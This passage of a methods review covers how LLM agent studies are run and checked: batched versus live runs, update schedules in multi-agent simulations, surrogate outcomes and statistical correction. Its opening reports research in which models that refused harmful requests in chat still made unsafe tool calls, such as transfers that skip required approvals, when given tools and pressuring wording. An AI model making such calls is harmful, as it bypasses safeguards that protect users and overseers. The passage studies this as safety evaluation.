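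*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared chat and tools directly. Its 2,304 prompts came in groups of three versions: a plain chat message, one with tools, and one with tools and wording meant to pressure the model into complying. Half of the requests were harmful, which gave 384 harmful groups for each of five open models. Twenty coded rules identified unsafe calls, such as a wire transfer that skips a required approval. The table shows how often each model refused in chat and, for the requests it refused, how often it made an unsafe call when it had tools.

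| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal, normal wording | Unsafe call after a chat refusal, pressuring wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

At worst, a model made an unsafe call for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. The chat test also wouldn't have ranked the models correctly. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but with normal wording, the share of refused requests for which Qwen made an unsafe call was more than twice Llama's.

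A low rate of unsafe calls doesn't always mean good judgement, because some models rarely use tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests with normal wording, and all of those calls were unsafe. In *Mind the GAP*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of its neutral-prompt runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But it used no tools in 74% of those neutral-prompt runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

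### Whether the tools or the loop make the difference

None of the three versions in *Behavior Beyond Text* had a loop. In each, the model produced one response and the software never executed the calls. The missing loop therefore can't explain the gap, so something about the request must have changed the model's behaviour.

The obvious explanation is the presence of tools, but the wording differed too, since the chat versions didn't mention tools and the others told the model to use particular ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) comes closer to separating them, because it gave the same user request to the same model, set up as either a chatbot or an agent. The models behaved substantially less safely as agents, so the agent format probably has an effect of its own, although an agent's input may differ from a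 chatbot's in more than its tool descriptions.

Measurements inside the models are consistent with this. Earlier research had linked refusals to a pattern of internal activity, and Gupta and colleagues found that this pattern was weaker with tools in four of the five models. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weaker pattern is therefore at most part of the explanation.

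A researcher can fix this by giving the model the real tool descriptions in the same single request and recording the call it makes, instead of asking what it would do. For the first step, this is equivalent to a live run if the prompt and settings are the same, because the history $h_0$ contains only the task and the call is a draw from $\pi(a_0 \mid h_0)$ in both cases. In the kettle case, repeated calls would show that the agent looks up the order first 90% of the time.

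Single calls can also establish that a model sometimes attempts a forbidden action, and they set a minimum for how often it does so over a whole run:

$$P(\text{forbidden call at any step}) \;\geq\; P(\text{forbidden call at the first step})$$

The bound can be very loose. If the refund agent always looks up the order before making a forbidden payment, the first call is harmless and the measured rate is zero. To test the payment in one call, the evaluator must supply the lookup and its result as history. This brings back the problems of replay, including the chance that the model recognises that the earlier steps are not its own.

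When simple code can simulate the tools, there is often little reason to limit a run to one model call. Cartagena and Teixeira's runs averaged one to three model calls each, and the whole experiment cost about $120.

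## Many agents updated in rounds

In a multi-agent study, each agent's environment includes the other agents. When a second model plays the customer, it answers each message before the agent writes the next. When agents update in rounds, they all read the same snapshot, so each can respond to what the others did in the last round but not in the current one.

### Four update schedules

An update schedule determines when each agent acts and how recent its information is. Let $x_i(t)$ be the state of agent $i$ after round $t$, such as its opinion or its last decision, and let $F$ be the model call that produces the next state. Under **synchronous** updating, every agent reads the previous round:

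$$x_i(t+1) = F\big(x_i(t),\ \{x_j(t)\}_{j \neq i}\big)$$

Under sequential updating, the agents act one after another, and each reads the new states of those that have already acted:

$$x_i(t+1) = F\big(x_i(t),\ \{x_j(t+1)\}_{j \text{ before } i},\ \{x_j(t)\}_{j \text{ after } i}\big)$$

Agents can act in the same order every round (**fixed order**), or the software can shuffle the order each round (**random order**). **Asynchronous** updating has no rounds. Each agent acts at its own random times, so one may act twice before another acts at all.

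Suppose the three refund agents that share a £100 fund are handling valid claims of £60, £50 and £30, and each pays if the balance it reads is large enough. With synchronous updating, all three read £100 and pay, overdrawing the fund by £40. In the fixed order listed, the first agent pays £60, the second reads £40 and refuses, and the third pays £30. The second customer would go unpaid in every repetition of the study, purely because of the order. With a random order, the third agent always pays, and the other two each pay in half of the possible orders.

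Synchronous updating needs one bulk request per round, while sequential updating needs three, one after another. A researcher can still batch a sequential study by running 1,000 independent funds in lockstep, with one agent from each fund in every bulk request. The number of calls stays the same, but the wait triples. If each batch takes an hour, ten rounds take 30 hours instead of 10.

Synchronous updating is sometimes more accurate than sequential updating. Bidders in a sealed auction choose without seeing one another's bids, so a sequential simulation would give later bidders information they shouldn't have. Sequential updating is more accurate for agents that draw on a common account, because each withdrawal changes the balance available to the next agent.

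### Two agents that want to agree

The update schedule can also determine whether a group ever settles. Suppose two agents each copy the other's current answer, and they start with "yes" and "no". If both update at once, they swap answers forever. If they take turns, the first switches to "no", which the second already holds, so neither changes again.

Language models sample their answers, so real agents would eventually break out of this cycle. Let $q$ be the probability that an agent switches when it sees a disagreement, and suppose that agents who agree stay as they are. In a synchronous round, they reach agreement only if exactly one of them switches. When they take turns, agreement fails only if neither does:

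$$P_{\text{sync}} = 2q(1-q), \qquad P_{\text{turns}} = 1-(1-q)^2 = 2q - q^2$$

The difference is $q^2$, the probability that both would switch in the same round.

| Chance of switching, $q$ | Agreement after one synchronous round | Agreement after one turn each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 9.75% |

The update schedule has little effect when agents seldom change their minds, but a large effect when they respond readily to each other.

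### The dispute over Nowak and May's patterns

Researchers who simulate societies with simple rules faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May published a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They placed the players on a square grid, where each played against its neighbours and then copied the highest scorer nearby. Cooperators and defectors both survived indefinitely, in complex, shifting patterns. For some payoffs, the share of cooperators settled at the same value from any starting point. Other researchers took the result as evidence that living in a fixed territory favours cooperation.

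All the players in Nowak and May's simulation updated at once. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), objected that natural and social systems rarely have a global clock. They reran the simulation on a grid of 99 by 99 players, with a single defector in the middle. With synchronous updating, they reproduced one of Nowak and May's symmetrical patterns after 217 generations. They then divided time into steps so short that at most one player updated in each, while keeping the average number of updates per generation the same. Within about 100 generations, every player was defecting. They reported that this happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

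The two versions diverge from the first moves. Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.85 against a cooperator, and all other outcomes earn nothing. Each player plays its eight neighbours and, as in the original simulation, itself. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns 8 × 1.85 = 14.8, while each of its neighbours earns 8. Under synchronous updating, all eight neighbours therefore switch to defecting at once, and the pattern stays symmetrical. If one neighbour updates first, the original defector's income drops to 7 × 1.85 = 12.95 before the next neighbour updates, so players in matching positions now face different situations.

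Huberman and Glance also tested whether synchronous updating could be defended as a stand-in for slow information. They kept the updates asynchronous but let players act on old scores. More cooperation survived with longer delays, but the behaviour did not simply reduce to that of the synchronous simulation. Stale information had therefore helped sustain cooperation, which is relevant to any batched study in which agents read a snapshot.

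Nowak and colleagues replied that the essential results remain valid in continuous time. The results also held when the researchers scattered the players at random in two or three dimensions and when the highest scorer did not always win. The reply makes it hard to argue that spatial cooperation is just an artefact of updating all players at once. But it defends the survival of cooperation in general, which is compatible with Huberman and Glance's finding that the outcome of a particular simulation could reverse. There is less reason to think the symmetrical patterns are general, since EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, an online guide to such models, links them to deterministic update rules and symmetrical starting positions.

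The guide also describes a case where the update schedule reverses an effect. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. When players cooperate with some probability instead of always or never, placing them on a grid increases cooperation under asynchronous updating and reduces it under synchronous updating. A researcher who simulated only one schedule would get the direction of the grid's effect wrong for systems that follow the other.

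Despite this history, *Agent Scheduling in Opinion Dynamics* (Weimer, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that published opinion models mostly don't justify their schedules and barely explain them. *Who Goes First?* (Comer, 2014) found that some designers never explicitly choose a schedule.

### Opinions among language models

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with language models. They simulated more than 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, that discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement. A network determined which agents exchanged messages and whether each message came from a friendly or an unfriendly source. In each of eight synchronous rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest messages, voted five times and wrote a message defending its majority vote.

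Agents became more convinced as they talked, and groups moved towards the correct answer on mathematics problems more often than away from it. On political statements, groups drifted to the right with three of the four models. The share of right-leaning groups rose from 75% to 96% with Gemma, for example, and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini. El and colleagues then fitted a formula from the physics of magnets, in which each agent's next opinion depends on its own leaning and its neighbours' influence. They used it to predict whole discussions from the opening votes.

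They point out that synchronised updates can create oscillations that would not occur in continuous time. GPT-4o-mini agents changed sides between consecutive rounds about a quarter of the time on political statements and over a third of the time on mathematics, so neighbours must often have switched in the same round, which could produce such oscillations. In most settings, agents that changed sides more than twice were the second most common type, after those that never did.

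El and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment asynchronously with GPT-4o-mini. They divided each of the eight time steps into 1,000 slices and gave every agent a probability of 0.0005 of acting in each slice. An agent that acted late in a step could read messages written earlier in that step. The table shows how often three methods correctly predicted the later opinions on new questions and new networks. The simplest method assumes that every agent keeps its first opinion. The other two use the fitted formula, one assuming that every agent reconsiders in every step and the other estimating the share that do.

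| Prediction method | Politics, synchronous | Politics, asynchronous | Mathematics, synchronous | Mathematics, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes sides | 71.6% | 76.9% | 57.7% | 65.0% |
| Formula, everyone reconsiders | 76.7% | 62.8% | 64.9% | 54.7% |
| Formula, estimated share reconsiders | 80.3% | 78.5% | 67.8% | 65.9% |

With asynchronous updates, the best formula's accuracy fell by only about two points, and El and colleagues describe the results as similar. However, its lead over a baseline that assumes nobody changes sides shrank from 8.7 points to 1.6 on politics and from 10.1 to 0.9 on mathematics. The formula that assumes everyone reconsiders went from beating that baseline to losing to it by at least ten points.

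The change of schedule may not be the only cause. The asynchronous agents also averaged four updates each instead of eight, so their opinions had less opportunity to move. In a given step, an agent had only a $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%, probability of acting at least once, which by itself would invalidate a formula that assumes 100%. An asynchronous run with eight updates per agent would separate the effect of order from the effect of fewer updates. The comparison also measures only prediction accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the growing conviction and the political drift depend on synchronous rounds.

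*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) tested a treatment effect directly. Twelve agents, all played by the small model Qwen3-4B, repeatedly estimated the probability that a claim about a fictional campus was true, after reading their neighbours' estimates. Depending on the run, an official source reached the three agents with the most connections, three agents chosen at random, or nobody in the second of six rounds. Imel and Qi ran 16 claims with 12 random starting points under synchronous, fixed-order and random-order updating, for a total of 124,416 updates. They measured error by the Brier score, the squared difference between an estimate and the truth (0 or 1).

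Giving the evidence to the best-connected agents instead of random ones lowered the final error by an estimated 0.0063 under synchronous updating, 0.0109 in a fixed order and 0.0048 in a random order. All three intervals include zero, so the experiment did not establish that targeting helps. The reduction was 0.0015 larger under synchronous than under random-order updating, with a 95% interval from −0.0093 to 0.0132.

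This is weak evidence that the conclusion survives a change of schedule. The interval rules out a difference as large as 0.02, the margin Imel and Qi chose in advance for practical decisions, but the result still doesn't count as equivalence under their decision rule. A difference of 0.0132 would also be about twice the synchronous targeting effect, enough to make random targeting the better policy when agents update in a random order. The spread of opinions did depend on the schedule. When the best-connected agents received the evidence, the final variance was 0.0049 under synchronous updating and 0.0024 in a fixed order, so a researcher studying convergence would get quite different answers from the two schedules.

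The study's main finding is that a result can be stable across schedules and still depend on how the researcher words the claim. Imel and Qi took 2,304 agent states from the simulation, replaced each claim with its opposite and adjusted all the probabilities to match. An agent that gives a claim 70% should give its opposite 30%, but the two answers added up to 118% on average. In a separate test with three small models, they ran pairs of groups that started from exactly opposite descriptions of the same situation. The groups should have remained mirror images, but after five synchronous rounds they no longer were with any of the models. Researchers who changed only the schedule would have missed this, because the wording stays the same.

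### Results that arrive together or one by one

The same choice arises inside a single agent system when a main agent hands parts of a task to subagents. The main agent can wait and read all their results together, or keep working and read each result as it arrives. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes on 200 tasks, including software repair, office work and planning. It tested nine agents, each using the same model for the main agent and its subagents, and ran every task three times in each mode.

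| Agent | Success, results together | Success, results one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.2% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| Mean | 29.7% | 26.0% |

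Every agent did worse when the results arrived one by one, and eight of the nine used more tokens. Only two of the 36 pairs of agents swapped places in the ranking, Sonnet with Terra and Luna with DeepSeek, and each pair was close in at least one mode.

A main agent that receives results one by one could wait for the rest, so the best possible policy would lose little beyond the extra calls. But as with the adaptivity gap, real agents do not necessarily use this freedom. In one scheduling task, the main agent gave its final answer while a subagent still held one of the two required sets of plans. The software then shut the subagent down and the task failed, whereas the same model passed when it received both sets together. In another task, two agents began working before any report had arrived and invented records that they should have decoded from a log. Zeng and colleagues caution that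 these examples do not prove that the delivery mode caused the failures, because the subagents ran separately in each mode and may have produced different results.

The benchmark also controlled the order in which results arrived. Its software held back finished results until certain conditions were met, for instance until the main agent had read a particular earlier report, and then released them one at a time, with a time limit to prevent deadlock. Zeng and colleagues designed these conditions to create difficult situations, such as an old offer arriving after the agent has saved a newer agreement, or a message reporting the same completed work twice. Controlling the order makes the runs comparable, but the 3.7-point gap might be different under natural timing, where these situations may be rarer.

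Zeng and colleagues separately scored how well agents handled the critical arrival in each task. The best agent scored 45.1 out of 100, and the average for duplicate reports was 8.6. Telling three agents to rebuild their plans after every result raised their scores by no more than 3.5 points. A study that delivers all results together would miss most of this weakness, because the main agent would not have built anything on the early results before seeing the late ones.

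### Batching without breaking cause and effect

Synchronous rounds can also be slow, because the whole group has to wait for its slowest member. *AI Metropolis* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2024) examined a well-known simulation of 25 agents in a small town, where each step represents ten seconds. Even with parallel calls, an average of only 1.94 requests were running at a time, because a few agents were planning or talking while the others had no requests to make. Yet the average agent depended on just 1.85 agents from the previous step, including itself.

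AI Metropolis lets agents run ahead when nobody behind them could affect what they see. Suppose agent $A$ is about to act in step $s_A$ and agent $B$ is still at an earlier step $s_B$. If agents can see $r$ squares and influence can travel at most $v$ squares per step, $A$ has to wait for $B$ whenever

$$\text{distance}(A,B) \leq r + (s_A - s_B + 1)\,v$$

In the town, $r = 4$ and $v = 1$. If $A$ is at step 20 and $B$ is at step 10, $B$ might move 10 squares closer before it catches up, $A$ might move one square towards $B$, and $A$ can see 4 squares. These distances add up to 15, so $A$ must wait if $B$ is within 15 squares but can act at once if $B$ is 16 squares away.

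Agents at the same step and within $r + v = 5$ squares of each other form a cluster. The software sends their requests in parallel, waits for all the answers and resolves any conflicts, such as two agents trying to enter the same bathroom. It then works out which agents can continue, and gives priority to requests from the earliest steps because those hold up the most agents.

This made the simulation 1.3 to 4.15 times as fast as parallel calls in synchronised steps did. A full day with 25 agents ran 1.44 times as fast on one graphics processor and 1.67 times as fast on eight. The largest gain, 4.15 times, came from a busy hour with 500 agents on eight processors. With 1,000 agents the gain fell to 3.94 times, because even the synchronised version then had enough requests to keep the processors occupied. The larger towns were copies of the original placed side by side, with little contact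 between them, which suits a method based on finding independent groups.

Xie and colleagues measured these speeds by replaying recorded runs with the same movements and text lengths. The test shows how much time the method saves, but not that live simulations would end the same way. Whether they would depends on the rule, which is sound as long as $r$ and $v$ limit influence. If one agent could telephone another across town, distance would no longer keep either of them from acting too early. The three refund agents can always affect each other through their shared fund, so the method would save them no time.

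The method also leaves the schedule unchanged. Agents in a cluster still act on the same snapshot, so any artefact of simultaneous updating remains. This probably matters little with ten-second steps, since people in a real town also act without knowing what others will do in the next few seconds. It would matter more if each step represented a day.

*MobileCity* (Ye, Bougie and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated resident its own clock and sends requests in a batch when enough have collected or every resident is waiting. This cut the time to simulate a weekday with 4,000 residents from 15,234 seconds to 3,734. But the published scheduling steps don't make residents wait for others to catch up, and residents can contact each other from anywhere. So one resident could already have reached 15:00 and spent the afternoon alone when another, still at 09:00, decides to suggest meeting for lunch.

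## Checking a batched study against live runs

To find out how far batched results are from live ones, a researcher has to run some of the cases both ways. These calibration pairs show whether a batched result also holds for live agents. If the result is an average, the researcher can also use the pairs to correct it.

### How to run the comparison

The study's claim determines what to compare between batched and live runs, so the researcher should write it down first. If the claim is about how often agents succeed, the researcher compares success rates. If it is about how behaviour develops over time, the researcher might compare the share of agents that give in at each successive appeal. A claim that a behaviour can occur takes less work to check, because the researcher can rerun live the cases in which the batched agent misbehaved and stop as soon as one live run shows the same behaviour.

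For every other claim, the calibration cases should be a random sample of the study's cases. If the shop has 2,100 refund requests, a program can pick 100 at random, and the researcher then runs each once as a batched approximation and once live, with the same model version, prompt and settings. Dropping live runs that crash could remove the hardest cases, so the researcher needs to set a rule for them in advance, such as repeating each crashed run once and counting it as a failure if it crashes again. In a multi-agent study, each case is a whole group of agents, so a 32-agent simulation run both ways counts as one pair.

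The 100 refund pairs might come out like this:

| | Live run succeeds | Live run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Batched run succeeds | 44 | 16 |
| Batched run fails | 4 | 36 |

The batched version succeeds in 60 of 100 cases and the live version in 48, a gap of 12 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 4 to 20. The two versions agree in 80% of cases, but that figure is a poor summary because ten disagreements in each direction would also give 80% agreement, with no gap.

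Some of the disagreement is noise, since two live runs of one request can also end differently. The researcher therefore repeats both the live and the batched run of each case, for the same reason that Gonuguntla's experiment needed control forks. Let $p$ be a case's chance of success live and $q$ its chance when batched, and let $D$ be the share of cases in which two independent runs disagree. Then

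$$D_{\text{batched, live}} - \tfrac12\left(D_{\text{live, live}} + D_{\text{batched, batched}}\right) = \mathbb{E}\left[(p-q)^2\right]$$

If repeated live runs disagree in 14% of cases and repeated batched runs in 10%, the noise floor is the average, 12%. The remaining 8 points are the mean squared difference between $p$ and $q$, so the two typically differ by about 28 points on a single case. This is a rough estimate, because with 100 cases each disagreement rate is uncertain by three or four points.

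When a language model grades the runs, its grading adds noise too. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) scored models on 36 conversations of up to eight turns, with error bars that include measured evaluator noise and variation between three training runs.

### Levels, rankings and treatment effects

Write the batched score of a policy as its live success plus a gap, $B(\pi) = S(\pi) + b(\pi)$. The level is right only if the gap is zero. For two policies,

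$$B(\pi') - B(\pi) = \left[S(\pi') - S(\pi)\right] + \left[b(\pi') - b(\pi)\right]$$

so a treatment effect is right if both versions of the agent have the same gap, however large it is. A ranking is right as long as the gaps don't differ by enough to reverse the order. A study can pass one of these tests and fail another, as in this invented example, where the reminder is the line telling the agent to read the refund rules.

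| Policy | Live success | Batched success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 48% | 60% |
| Agent B | 40% | 52% |
| Agent A with the reminder | 56% | 60% |

Every batched level is too high, but the batched study still ranks A above B and gets the eight-point difference between them right. However, like the earlier fixed-phase study, it misses the reminder's effect, which is eight points here.

Checking the level of a success rate requires only paired batched and live results from one policy, but checking a ranking requires live runs of several agents. A rank correlation based on only a few agents is imprecise, as in *DigiData*, which used six. Agents with similar success rates may also switch order by chance. With 100 independent live runs each, the difference between two agents' success rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so two sets of live runs could easily disagree about the order of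 agents that are 5 points apart.

Treatment effects take the most runs to check, because the researcher needs pairs both with and without the treatment. If each gap has a standard error of 4.3 points, as in the refund example, and the two samples are independent, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of 6.1 points. An eight-point error in the treatment effect could go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 930 pairs in each condition, although using the same cases in both conditions usually lowers that number.

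### What medicine learned about substitute outcomes

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover is slow, so many trials measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate as valid when a test for the treatment's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for its effect on the true outcome.

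*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria that follow from Prentice's work. Let $Z$ be the treatment (here, the reminder), $S$ the surrogate (batched success) and $T$ the true outcome (live success).

1. The treatment affects $T$.
2. The treatment affects $S$.
3. $T$ depends on $S$.
4. Once $S$ is known, the treatment tells us nothing more about $T$, so $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$.

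A correlation between batched and live results supports only the third criterion. In the refund pairs, that correlation is 0.62, but the second criterion isn't met because the reminder has no effect on batched success. The fourth isn't met either. Without the reminder, the live agent succeeds in 44 of the 60 cases (73%) in which the batched agent succeeds. If the live agent succeeds in 52 of those 60 cases (87%) with the reminder, the same batched result corresponds to a different chance of live success.

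The best-known failure of a surrogate measure in medicine concerns irregular heartbeats. Patients who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave one of these drugs to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The surrogate predicted which patients were likely to die, but it gave the wrong direction for the drugs' effect on deaths.

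*Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) also describes the opposite error. Interferon gamma protected patients with a rare immune disease from serious infections but had no effect on the laboratory markers that doctors expected to explain the benefit. A trial that measured only those markers would have missed the benefit, just as the batched study misses the reminder.

Ellenberg also warns that a surrogate suited to one class of treatments may fail for treatments that work by a different mechanism. The same is true for agents. A line asking for leniency mainly changes the final decision, which the model still makes in a fixed-phase study. The reminder, however, changes what the agent looks up, and in a fixed-phase study code decides that. A researcher who has checked the batched study with several leniency prompts therefore still knows little about whether it is accurate for reminders.

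Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe how later statisticians separated two questions: whether a surrogate predicts the outcome for individual patients, and whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. In an agent study, where the batched result is the surrogate for the live one, 100 calibration pairs provide 100 data points on the first question, but each treatment provides only one on the second. A researcher who wants to screen 50 prompts by batch would first have to test a fair number of prompts both in batch and live.

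Few surrogates could pass Prentice's test in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so a surrogate can meet the fourth criterion even if the treatment's effects on the two aren't causally linked. The criteria are most useful for showing why correlation isn't enough. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, advise trial teams to consider measuring the true outcome as well, which for an agent study means some live runs in every treatment group.

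### Correcting a batched average

For a claim about a level, calibration pairs can do more than reveal a gap. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, present a method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Here the predictions are batched results. Let $f_i$ and $Y_i$ be 1 if the batched and live runs of pair $i$ succeed and 0 if they fail, and let $\tilde f_j$ be the batched results for the cases without a live run. With $n$ pairs and $N$ other cases, the corrected success rate is

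$$\hat S = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - Y_i)$$

The shop's other 2,000 requests succeed 62% of the time in the batched study. In the 100 pairs, the batched version succeeds 12 percentage points more often than the live one. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

Its standard error depends on how much the paired differences vary:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1856}{100}+\frac{0.2356}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.044$$

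The difference $f_i - Y_i$ is +1 for 16 of the 100 pairs, −1 for 4 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.1856. The variance of the batched results is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. The live runs alone give an estimate of 48% with a standard error of 5.0 points. Matching the corrected estimate's standard error of 4.4 points would take about 126 live runs, so the 2,000 batched runs add about as much precision as 26 extra live runs.

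This gain is modest, and the correction can also make the estimate less precise. If batched and live results were uncorrelated, subtracting one from the other would only add noise, and the standard error would rise to about 7 points. When the two success rates are similar, the plain correction helps only if the correlation between batched and live results is above roughly 0.5.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this problem with a weight $\lambda$ that determines how much the batched results count:

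$$\hat S_\lambda = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)$$

A weight of 0 ignores the batched runs, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The weight with the smallest error is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(f,Y)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)} = \frac{0.152}{1.05 \times 0.24} \approx 0.60$$

The estimate is then 48% + 0.60 × (62% − 60%) ≈ 49%, with a standard error of 4.0 points. The same batched runs now add about as much precision as 58 extra live runs would. If the batched results carried no information, the weight would be close to 0 and the researcher would lose almost no precision by including them. This is why Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic can say that tuning is essentially never worse than using the trusted data alone.

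Most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred batched runs. With 400 other cases instead of 2,000, the tuned estimate would gain the equivalent of 45 live runs, and an unlimited number of cases would raise that gain to only 63. If a live run costs $1, the full set of 2,100 batched runs saves money only if each costs less than about 3 cents. For the smaller set of 500, the limit is about 9 cents. A researcher who wants only one success rate may do better to spend the whole budget on live runs.

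### A test with robots

The closest published test of this approach comes from robotics, where the simulator is a physics program and a live run uses a real arm. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a digital copy of each. They repeatedly drew 60 of these objects, each paired with its digital copy, and added as many as 700 objects that they tested only in simulation.

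Badithela and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated scores for a policy trained to pick up a tomato. Adding the simulations narrowed the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. By their measure of trials saved, getting the same precision from real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. For a second policy, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the simulations saved over 20% by the same measure. When the hardest of the four positions was left out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved nothing. The policy and simulator hadn't changed, so a good correlation on one set of cases doesn't guarantee one on a narrower set.

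They also averaged 20 slightly different simulations for each real starting position, because a single simulated run is a noisy prediction. Researchers can do the same with cheap batched runs. With the noise levels assumed for the refund example, averaging many repeats of each batched run would raise the maximum value of 100 pairs from 163 live runs to about 195.

### When the correction fails

The method assumes that the pairs and the other cases come from the same distribution. Suppose half of the refund requests are simple, with a gap of 2 points, and half are complicated, with a gap of 22. The expected gap in a random sample is 12 points. A researcher who runs only simple requests live, because they finish sooner, would subtract 2 points and report 60% instead of 50%. Oversampling complicated cases is fine if the researcher knows each case's chance of selection and weights the results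 accordingly. Badithela and colleagues had to relax this assumption because their extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones.

A correction also applies only to the policy it was estimated for. If the shop switches to a new model or adds the reminder to the prompt, $b(\pi)$ may change, and the old pairs don't show by how much. In the table above, subtracting Agent A's 12-point gap from its score with the reminder would give 48%, but the live rate is 56%.

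The researcher must also finalize the batched method before looking at the pairs. Someone who keeps rewriting the batched prompt until it matches 100 live runs has fitted it to those runs and needs new pairs to measure the remaining gap. The standard errors above also rely on a normal approximation, which is less reliable with small samples. Badithela and colleagues used intervals that remain valid with few pairs, but these are wider.

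### Predicting agent scores from ordinary questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) goes further than batching an agent and leaves the agent out. It predicts a model's score on an agent benchmark from the model's answers to 100 ordinary test questions, chosen from 19 existing benchmarks in subjects such as logic, coding and planning.

Song and colleagues used 14 models with known scores on a pool of questions and on four agent benchmarks. They selected 100 questions from the pool. Some were the questions whose scores ranked the models most like the agent benchmark did, and the others also had to capture the broad differences between models across the whole pool. A linear regression then predicted a model's benchmark score from its answers. To test the method, they held out each model in turn and used only the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the regression.

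| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repair with images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

The average error is 3.8 points, and the method costs about a hundredth as much as running the agents. A standard regression, restricted so heavily that its rank correlation was 0, had an average error of 7.5 points, which is probably close to the error from predicting the average score for every model. The error is smallest on SWE-bench Verified, but the ranking is also least accurate there. The models' scores on that benchmark must be close together, so a small error can still put two of them in the wrong order.

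Testing on held-out models is very important when there are so few models. Lasso, another regression method, had an average error of 0.5 points on the models it was fitted to and 5.7 points on held-out models. For PACE, the average error rose from 2.9 to 3.8 points.

Of the 100 questions PACE uses to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 63 are visual puzzles or questions about pictures of web pages, even though the benchmark contains no images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models most sharply. But improving only a model's ability to interpret images would raise its predicted score for software repair without making it better at repairing software. PACE also can't measure the effect of a new agent prompt or tool, because the 100 questions involve neither.

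Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to monitor a model during training. Their test compares finished models, so it doesn't directly show that PACE can measure a treatment effect, such as the effect of more training. They warn that errors may be larger for new kinds of model, that they tested only 14 models, and that all four benchmarks used the same agent program, OpenHands. Developers could also train on the 100 questions once they know them. The method seems best suited to choosing which models to test fully in live runs.

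### Stopping live runs early

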